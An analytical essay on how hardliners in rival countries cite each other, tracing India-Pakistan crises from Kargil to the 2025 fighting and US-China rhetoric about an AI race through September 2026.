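Vajpayee and Sharif signed a declaration in Lahore on 21 February 1999 that committed both countries to reducing the risk of nuclear war. Pakistani soldiers were already crossing the Line of Control near Kargil and occupying mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. India discovered them in May and lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. In July Sharif agreed in Washington to withdraw. He told Pakistanis in a speech that war would only multiply both countries' problems (SATP, *Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's Address to the Nation*, 1999).

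Nobody now seriously disputes that the army carried out the Kargil operation, although Pakistan at first attributed it to Kashmiri fighters. Who authorised it is still disputed. Sharif says that the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, kept it from him, while Musharraf said he had briefed Sharif. Musharraf's popularity rose during the fighting, according to Pakistan Link, and in October he overthrew Sharif. Sharif had just tried to dismiss him, so Musharraf's hard line on India does not fully explain the coup.

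Official involvement is harder to establish in the later attacks. On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament and killed nine people. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Jaish-e-Muhammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba, and accused Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI, of supporting them. India sent about half a million troops to the border and kept them there for most of 2002. Musharraf denied any official role but banned both groups in January 2002. Two years later Javed Ashraf Qazi, a former head of the ISI, told Pakistan's senate that Jaish had carried out the attack. His statement is strong evidence against the group, but it does not show that the state ordered the attack.

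The two governments had been talking for more than four years when ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai in November 2008 and killed 166 people. Pakistan's foreign minister was in Delhi for talks that day. Pakistan's interior minister acknowledged in February 2009 that the attack had been partly planned in his country. David Headley, a Pakistani American who had scouted the targets, told a Chicago court in 2011 that an officer he knew as Major Iqbal, from Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, had paid for his work. Headley was testifying under a plea deal, and he did not think the agency's top leaders had known. Pakistan denies that the ISI was involved.

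The timing of Kargil and Mumbai suggests that soldiers or militants were trying to wreck diplomacy. Gunmen also attacked the Indian air base at Pathankot in January 2016, a week after Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a surprise visit to Lahore. Pakistan Telegraph's *Normalising ties with country hell-bent on creating mayhem, terror inexplicable* quoted Manish Tewari, a member of parliament from Congress, the main opposition party, as saying in July 2026 that every Indian effort to reach out had ended this way.

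Tewari exaggerates the pattern. The attack on Parliament came five months after the Agra summit failed, and several of the worst attacks came when there were no serious talks to disrupt. Attacks also do not always end talks. Bombs on Mumbai's commuter trains killed more than 180 people in July 2006, and India suspected militants backed by Pakistan, but two months later the two governments agreed to resume talks.

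### Did Pulwama and Balakot move votes?

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Muhammad claimed the attack. The Conversation's *India election: how Narendra Modi won with an even bigger majority* points out that the bomber was a local Kashmiri, so voters might have blamed Modi's policies in the region. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a Jaish training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan, though there is some evidence that the bombs missed. The next day Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot, but soon returned him.

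The BJP had been worried about unemployment and rural discontent before the attack. It then fought the April and May election largely on national security and increased its seats from 282 to 303. ISAS (2019), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, said the government had turned a serious security failure into a publicity success.

Surveys by the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a Delhi research institute, support a modest version of this account. Seminar's *How nationalism helped the BJP* uses them to argue that the attack and the air strike contributed to the victory and limited the damage from a weak economy. In slides for a Brookings Institution event, Vaishnav (2019) judged that Balakot probably gave the party a boost and showed that voters became less concerned about jobs as the campaign went on. But 32 per cent of BJP voters said they would not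 have voted for the party's alliance without Modi as its candidate for prime minister. ISAS (2020) lists national security as only one of six main factors in the victory, alongside Modi's popularity, caste and religion, welfare schemes, and the party's growth in new regions and in the countryside.

These explanations overlap, since a popular leader may owe some of his popularity to an air strike. In *Who Rallies Around the Flag?* (2021), Vaishnav and Jamie Hintson tried to isolate the effect of the attack by measuring how far voters in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, lived from the home towns of the men killed at Pulwama. Tens of thousands of people attended the men's funeral processions, so if grief and patriotism helped the BJP, its vote should have risen most near the funerals.

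After the Pulwama attack, support for the BJP fell in the constituencies it already held. Vaishnav and Hintson think this was most likely because people there blamed the party in power for the deaths. A BJP spokesman replied that nobody could draw such sweeping conclusions from one study, according to Madhyamam's *Support for BJP waned after Pulwama attacks*.

This result differs from the Israeli studies, in which the right gained most in places that attacks had hit. It does not rule out a national swing to the BJP, because comparing places near and far from the funerals cannot detect a change that affected all of them. Vaishnav and Hintson accept that the country rallied behind Modi. People far away may have seen mainly the air strike, while those near a funeral also saw the deaths that the government had failed to prevent.

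### The 2021 ceasefire and the election of 2024

In August 2019 Modi's government ended the special autonomy of Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan suspended trade and expelled the Indian high commissioner. Two weeks later its prime minister, Imran Khan, gave the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, another three years in office, citing the "regional security environment". Bajwa appears to have gained from India's move, although Khan also relied on his support at home.

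Bajwa used part of his extra term to lower tension. In February 2021 the two armies announced that they would again respect the ceasefire along the Line of Control, after a year in which India had counted more than 5,000 violations. The next month he said it was time to bury the past. India was facing Chinese troops in the Himalayas and Pakistan was short of money, so neither wanted a second problem. The ceasefire largely held for four years, until April 2025, under an elected Hindu nationalist government in India and a powerful army in Pakistan, which is evidence that hardliners in office do not always drive each other to be tougher.

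India had gone five years without a major crisis with Pakistan before its 2024 election, but BJP ministers still campaigned on toughness. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India would enter Pakistan to kill terrorists who fled there. The party won 240 seats, 32 short of a majority, and Modi had to govern with allies. Voters were worried about jobs and prices, and the opposition warned lower-caste voters that the BJP might take away their quotas in education and public employment.

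The loss is consistent with the party needing a foreign threat, but also with Pakistan rarely deciding Indian elections, and the longer record better supports the second explanation.

| Election | Recent crisis with Pakistan | Governing party before the vote | BJP seats (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kargil | BJP | 182 (no change) |
| 2004 | None | BJP | 138 (−44) |
| 2009 | Mumbai | Congress | 116 (−22) |
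| 2014 | None | Congress | 282 (+166) |
| 2019 | Pulwama and Balakot | BJP | 303 (+21) |
| 2024 | None | BJP | 240 (−63) |

The BJP's largest gain came without a crisis. After the Mumbai attacks, the Congress government gained even though it had not struck Pakistan. Voters may therefore rally behind whoever is in office rather than behind hawks. Seats or votes alone can also mislead. In 1999, Vajpayee's personal popularity rose by 9.6 per cent after Kargil, but the BJP's share of the vote fell by 1.8 points, according to the Indian news site The Quint. The share fell partly because the party left more constituencies to its allies.

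### From Munir's speech to the fighting of May 2025

On 16 April 2025 Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, told a convention of overseas Pakistanis that Kashmir was their country's "jugular vein". He asked them to teach their children that they were "different from Hindus". He was invoking the two-nation theory, the idea behind Pakistan's creation that the Muslims and Hindus of British India were separate nations. Six days later gunmen near the Kashmiri resort of Pahalgam killed 26 people, nearly all of them Hindu tourists, after checking their religion.

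India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said there was "clearly some connection" between Munir's views and the killers' conduct (Outlook India, *Jaishankar Links Pahalgam Attack To Pakistan Army Chief's 'Extreme Religious Outlook'*). His remark meets the second step of the test, since a minister in a hardline government was quoting a hardliner on the other side. But it is a weak explanation of the attack, because Pakistani leaders had called Kashmir their jugular vein for decades, and the attackers may have begun planning before Munir's speech. India would also have responded to the massacre if Munir had said nothing.

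The Resistance Front claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India considers the group a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. India's official account, *Statement by Foreign Secretary* (Indian Embassy in Bern, 2025), blamed Lashkar and described the killers as Pakistani or trained in Pakistan. The United States listed The Resistance Front as a terrorist organisation that July. Pakistan denied any role and offered to cooperate with an international inquiry, which India declined. No public evidence shows that Munir or his officers ordered the attack.

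The day after the attack, India suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which since 1960 has divided the rivers that irrigate most of Pakistan's farmland. On 7 May it struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor. The targets included the headquarters of Lashkar and Jaish in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two sides dispute the number. Both then used drones and missiles, and on 10 May they attacked each other's air bases. President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire that day, though India says the two armies agreed to it directly with each other.

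Each government says the other started the war. Jaishankar told a German newspaper that India had taken "measured" steps against terrorists and that the Pakistani military had then opened fire (Wyssuwa, 2025, *We sent the terrorists a signal*). Pakistan counts the Indian strikes as the first attack by one state on the other.

Under a new policy that Modi announced on 12 May, India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not be deterred by Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that backed them. If the Indian government means this, a few gunmen could start a war between two nuclear powers, even if no general in Pakistan knew of their plans.

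India has not applied the policy automatically. On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. India called it terrorism, and investigators reported links to Jaish, but India did not strike Pakistan.

### What Pakistan's army gained

Munir was unpopular with many Pakistanis before the fighting. Khan, the country's best-known politician, had been in prison since 2023, and his supporters blamed the army. Ara's *The war with India revives the army's popularity in Pakistan* describes rising prices and more frequent militant attacks in the north-west and south-west.

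The conflict quickly improved the army's reputation. Gallup Pakistan surveyed the public between 13 and 18 May and found that 96 per cent thought Pakistan had won and 93 per cent said their opinion of the armed forces had improved, according to Geo News' *97% of Pakistanis hail army's performance during recent clashes with India*. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the pollsters asked people during a week of national celebration whether their opinion had changed, rather than comparing answers from before and after the conflict. An earlier round had only about 500 respondents, according to Al Jazeera's *How conflict with India helped boost the Pakistan military's domestic image*, and some people may hesitate to criticise the army to a stranger. Gallup Pakistan's director, Bilal Gilani, warned that the support could disappear if the generals seemed to overreach in politics.

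Officers also gained posts and money. During the crisis the government gave the head of the ISI the additional post of national security adviser. On 20 May it promoted Munir to field marshal, a rank that only one Pakistani had held before. It cited his "strategic brilliance" in defeating the enemy, according to The Diplomat's *Military's Popularity Surge Reshapes Pakistan's Political Landscape After India Clashes* (2025). In June the government raised the defence budget by about 20 per cent while cutting total spending.

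In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution. It made the army chief also chief of defence forces, a new post with authority over the navy and air force. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and created a commander of the nuclear forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. A field marshal now keeps the rank for life and has lifelong immunity from prosecution. Munir became chief of defence forces in December for a five-year term.

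The promotion is the best evidence in the Indian-Pakistani rivalry for the third step, because the government gave the conflict as its reason. The amendment is weaker evidence. Its supporters said the fighting had shown the need for a unified command, but Munir's formal power was already growing. In November 2024, six months before the conflict, parliament had extended the service chiefs' terms from three years to five. The governing coalition got the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house only after a court ruling in June 2025 took seats from Khan's party. The amendment also made a change unrelated to India, creating a constitutional court above the Supreme Court.

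The fighting may have made Munir too popular to oppose, while the votes came from domestic politics. He has since gained influence for other reasons too. By October 2026 he was carrying messages between Washington and Tehran (Syed, 2026, *CDF Munir-Pezeshkian Meeting Raises Peace Hopes*). A Gallup report on Pakistan also found that economic optimism and approval of the country's leaders had risen, so the conflict may not explain all of the army's recovery.

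### An army that need not win elections

Hardliners in the two countries need different things from a crisis. The BJP gains from one only if voters are still thinking about Pakistan when they vote and trust the party more than its rivals on security. In May 2025 the next national election was four years away. The party's alliance won a large majority in the state of Bihar that November, but the BJP had already recovered from its 2024 losses by winning Haryana, Maharashtra and Delhi before the Pahalgam attack. The alliance had also given cash to millions of women in Bihar shortly before the vote.

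The Pakistani army can gain power from a crisis within days, through promotions and budgets that no election will reverse, and it can keep that power after public enthusiasm fades. If a civilian government wants better relations with India, the officers who would lose influence can obstruct the policy, as Musharraf did at Kargil.

Pakistan's army depends on seeming to win. Defeat by India in 1971 forced its leader, General Yahya Khan, out of office. Naurath and Ray report in *Pakistanis Still Rate Military Tops Among National Institutions* that the share of Pakistanis with confidence in the military fell from 86 to 78 per cent after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011 without the army's knowledge. Humiliation by an outside power can therefore weaken hardliners. The fighting of May 2025 ended after four days with no clear loser, so both Modi and Munir could claim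 victory. If leaders expect such an outcome again, they have less to fear from another round of fighting.

### Attacks or pretexts

Indian officials say they strike Pakistan because terrorists kill Indians, and they reject the idea that rhetoric drives their policy. On 15 October 2026 Singh cited the attacks at Uri in 2016, Pulwama and Pahalgam when he promised a stronger response to any future attack, according to Open Magazine's *Rajnath Singh warns Pakistan of a bigger strike if terror attacks continue* (2026).

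The order of events supports him, since each of India's three acknowledged cross-border operations from 2016 to 2025 followed a massacre. The opposition's behaviour supports him too. Tewari's party often attacks Modi, but Tewari made his remark about Indian peace efforts while condemning a letter that urged the two governments to talk. The letter had 117 signatories, 61 from India and 56 from Pakistan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Indian and Pakistani leaders urge Narendra Modi, Sharif to revive diplomacy*. If a moderate government would have followed much the same policy, the BJP's hardliners explain less of it.

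Pakistani officials say India uses attacks as pretexts. In October 2026 Tahir Andrabi, a Pakistani ambassador, told a UN committee that under its "new normal" India claimed a right to strike "on any pretext it can manufacture", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns UN of India's false flag op* (2026). He complained that India avoided dialogue while expanding its arsenal, and said the last formal talks on military confidence-building were in 2012. Pakistan also accuses India of sponsoring militants who attack Pakistanis, which India denies.

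No good evidence supports the claim that India staged the Pahalgam attack. A weaker version of the Pakistani argument, that politics affects how India chooses to respond to an attack, is more plausible. India did not strike Pakistan after Mumbai, the deadliest of these attacks, or after the Delhi bombing of 2025, but it did after Pulwama and Pahalgam. India can answer that its restraint in 2008 did not stop the attacks. It can also defend refusing a joint inquiry by pointing out that it let Pakistani investigators visit Pathankot in 2016 and no convictions followed.

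Both accounts allow for a loop in which hardliners make a real conflict worse. Militant violence began the crises of 2019 and 2025, and hostile speeches between the two governments don't explain it. After India struck, however, Pakistan's army grew stronger at home, and Indian ministers then cited its power as a reason for their own policy. In December 2025 Jaishankar said that much of India's problem came from Pakistan's military and alluded to "not-so-good" military leaders, which people took to mean Munir. Pakistan's government responded by praising its armed forces as a pillar of national security, according to The Pioneer's *EAM Jaishankar remarks criticised* (2025). This exchange fits the fourth step, but only as rhetoric. Nobody has shown that the BJP won votes or changed its policy because of Munir's promotion.

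Such exchanges had become routine by late 2026. The day after Singh's October speech, Pakistan's foreign ministry condemned his "provocative remarks" and promised a forceful response to any aggression (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression*, 2026). Singh had said in July that India would discuss nothing with Pakistan except the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. The Indus treaty was still suspended in November, when Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in an interview that a return to dialogue "depends on New Delhi" (The Express Tribune, *Dar puts onus of talks on India*, 2026).

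India and Pakistan stayed in contact in private. In June 2026 officials from both foreign ministries met in Colombo with retired officers, former diplomats and politicians, including a senior figure from the BJP. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reports that they discussed terrorism, water and how to communicate in a crisis. Some people linked to the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, had begun to argue that isolating Pakistan was not working. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds said the general view was that Modi's government was not yet ready to change its policy.

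## The United States and China on AI: who cites whom

The United States and China have never fought over artificial intelligence, and neither has used it to threaten the other as openly as Indian and Pakistani leaders threaten each other over Kashmir. In this rivalry, a hardliner is someone who would rather outbuild the other country or hold it back than make agreements with it. Hardliners in each country mostly cite the other's plans, products and trade restrictions to support AI race rhetoric, the public argument that a country must develop advanced AI faster because a rival would otherwise win.

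People mean two things by winning the AI race. The modest sense is leading in a technology that matters to a country's economy and armed forces, as aircraft or electronics might. The stronger sense depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as very capable people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AGI to take over AI research itself, so that even a small lead would keep growing. They think the leader would soon have superintelligence, which is AI far beyond any human, and could use it to design weapons that disarm every rival. Second place in such a race would be a disaster, not just the commercial and military disadvantage it is in the modest sense.

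The table lists the main statements since 2017 and how each refers to the other country.

| Date | Statement | Status | Reference to the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's AI development plan | Official policy | Indirect, to "major developed countries" |
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt's speech in Washington | Commentary | Recites the plan's target dates |
| July 2019 | China's defence white paper | Official policy | Names the United States |
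| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Official advice | Names China's plans and progress |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the UN | Official speech | "A certain developed country" |
| November 2024 | US-China commission's "Manhattan Project" proposal | Official advice | Written as part of a report on China |
| January 2025 | David Sacks on DeepSeek | Official comment | Names a Chinese product |
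| April 2025 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | Official speech | None by name |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Official policy | Names China |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang's governance proposals | Official policy | None by name |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay | Commentary | Names China as a danger |
| September 2026 | Chinese replies | Official and state media | Name the United States or Amodei |
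| September 2026 | Statements after Xi's visit to Washington | Official statements | Name the other country as a partner in talks |

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

Chinese interest in AI rose sharply after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in ancient China. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes how Chinese officers held seminars on what the victory implied for command in war, and how a general responsible for military science warned that whoever did not disrupt would be disrupted. The officers were also studying American plans, which Chinese military writers were citing before most Americans had heard of any Chinese plans. One was the Third Offset, a strategy the Pentagon had announced in 2014 for staying ahead of China and Russia with robots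 and autonomous systems.

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's targets were to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, to lead in some areas by 2025, and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that the major developed countries were promoting it to strengthen their economies and security. It did not describe the United States as an enemy, and it admitted that China was behind in basic theory and high-end chips. Most of the plan concerns industry, medicine, cities and education, but it also calls for AI in military command and equipment.

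Americans in technology and defence noticed the plan at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to it. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That November Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company and an adviser to the Pentagon, told a Washington audience that the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030. He added that the Chinese government had said so itself. The government had actually set milder goals, which Schmidt turned into a forecast of American defeat.

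Other claims had even less evidence to support them. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators who were questioning him about a privacy scandal that Chinese companies were a strategic threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his prepared notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen those companies.

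### Two American commissions and China's first replies

Chinese leaders used competitive language in the same years. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. His speech did not mention the United States, but the government's defence white paper of July 2019 accused the Americans of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through innovation and warned that China's own forces risked technological surprise. The white paper officially cited an American threat, although it concerned military technology in general.

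In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, with Schmidt as chairman. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It also said that it took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. That target came from the 2017 plan, so the commission based its advice to Congress partly on an aspiration in a Chinese planning document.

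Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 American officials at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. He says they then came to worry mainly about China, because it seemed likely to misuse AI and because it might gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

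In a UN Security Council debate on AI in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not name the United States but accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. He also urged states to oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which followed in October, opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers too, and like Zhang's speech it was a response more to American actions than to American speeches.

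The strong version of race rhetoric reached a wide American audience in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he described what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for a race to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

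In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, officially recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the recommendation had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy. Most policymakers in Washington still had the more modest goal of a general technological lead over China.

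### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called it a wake-up call. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, had just taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

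American hawks drew different lessons from the same model. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety, because China would not have imposed such rules on itself. Trump had cancelled the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, argued that R1 made chip restrictions more important. Sacks, by contrast, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Both men cited China in support of policies they already favoured.

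R1 was a commercial product, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had complained about American policy but had not threatened anyone. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, cited his complaint as evidence that the restrictions worked. She quoted him as saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, while "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

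In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In March, OpenAI warned the White House in a policy submission about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Chinese writing in those months was more varied. In a February commentary in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The newspaper also carried an article by China's economic planning agency comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In April Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master high-end chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and said that AI could be a public good for the whole world.

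On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by saying the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. One part covers countering Chinese influence in international bodies. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, criticizes Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The conference date was fixed in advance, so his proposals were not simply an answer to the Action Plan. But people there had read the plan, and one moderate cited the American threat in it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described this Chinese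 participant's complaint to Transformer: the plan's first line made life harder for Chinese people who wanted safety rules.

### The Chinese replies of September 2026

Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing that AI companies must slow down and that this would eventually require cooperation with China. He also wrote that it would be a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead in AI, and asked Washington to keep denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Trump played down the idea of a slowdown the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

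A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had made a separate accusation, that Chinese developers were copying the abilities of American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Chinese officials were answering both complaints at about the same time.

The foreign ministry's answer was the mildest. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the commerce ministry rejected the distillation claims as groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry went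 further, calling Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. If that account is right, Chinese officials treated the opinion of one chief executive, whose main proposal Trump was resisting, as evidence of what the United States wanted.

State media were harsher. *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to *People's Daily*, wrote in an editorial that the essay was full of measures to contain China and in essence a "Cold War playbook". In a news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), it quoted the passage about grave danger and attributed it to business motives. One of its experts, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, made a more serious objection, pointing out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on safety while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia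 Society, an American institution, told the Associated Press that people in Beijing would ask what cooperation could look like on those terms.

The essay also entered Chinese discussion outside the official press. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his programming skill within a year, but saw no point in slowing down because other companies would carry on. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post is good evidence of how one engineer felt, but Liu was describing a race between companies and did not speak for the government.

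Less than two weeks later Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement on the summit as short on detail. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement.

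Wu writes that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important because the two powers could now set up working groups to stop problems from escalating. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against race rhetoric in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He wrote that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as a fiction and in important ways still was one. A race needs two sides, but he found the strong version of the story almost only in the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He argued that the actual race to AGI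 is mainly between American companies. His later article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025 as its main guide to using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide usefulness more than an endpoint to be reached. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. But the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh,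 so it does not independently confirm his view.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also rely on him but add an argument about American behaviour. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip restrictions, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the strong version would hardly let a company sell its rival the means to win. Some of Trump's advisers did not believe it. One, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

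Those who think the contest is real point to what China has built. On one measure Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, says China accounts for more than 70 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to leading American ones. The performance figures are stronger evidence than the patent counts, which are a poor guide to quality.

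Amadori and colleagues also point to a plan, announced by the state-owned Bank of China, to put 1 trillion yuan into AI and robotics, and to reports that Beijing had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Ordinary industrial policy could explain the money. The travel advice shows that Beijing feared losing secrets and that Americans might detain Chinese researchers as bargaining chips, but not that it was trying to reach AGI first.

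Abiri makes the boldest claim about Chinese rhetoric, that party leaders describe AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The speeches he quotes do not go that far. Xi spoke of high ground and self-reliance, and Zhang Jun complained of obstruction. The closest match is Gao Wen's article, which was not a statement of policy. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, more cautiously describes a sense in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that technological competition is becoming zero-sum.

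Chinese companies are a better counterexample to Ó hÉigeartaigh. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These companies have had much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Still, American companies are not the only ones pursuing AGI.

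The two sides are partly arguing about different races. The modest race is real, and was by 2017, when China's government set itself the goal of leading the world in AI. The word "fiction" fits only the strong version, in which the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. Americans were making that claim before they had good evidence for it, as Altman's story and Aschenbrenner's "if and when" both show. Nothing in China's published policy has since confirmed it, but that is limited evidence, because a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan and outsiders cannot see what Chinese leaders say in private. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story could become self-fulfilling, and British experts raise the same concern in essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

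### Threat and citation in each direction

The first step of the four-step test, a threat from hardliners, is clearest on the American side. Senior officials have said the United States should dominate AI, prominent executives have said China must not be allowed to lead, and the government has restricted China's access to chips. These statements and restrictions give Chinese readers good reason to think powerful Americans want to hold their country back.

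This step is weaker on the Chinese side, because the public record contains no comparable call by a Chinese leader to dominate the world through AI or to stop Americans from developing it. Americans usually cite the 2017 plan, which China's cabinet wrote mainly to develop the economy. They have real reason to worry about the plan's military passages and the Chinese army's interest in AI since AlphaGo. But the same software can plan a factory's deliveries or an army's, so a programme to lead in AI looks threatening whatever its purpose. This security dilemma can arise without any hawks in Beijing.

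Both sides take the second step, citation. Americans have cited Chinese plans since 2017 and Chinese products since DeepSeek, usually by name. Chinese officials have cited American hegemony since at least 2019, often without naming the country. By September 2026, they and the state press were responding to individual Americans within two days.

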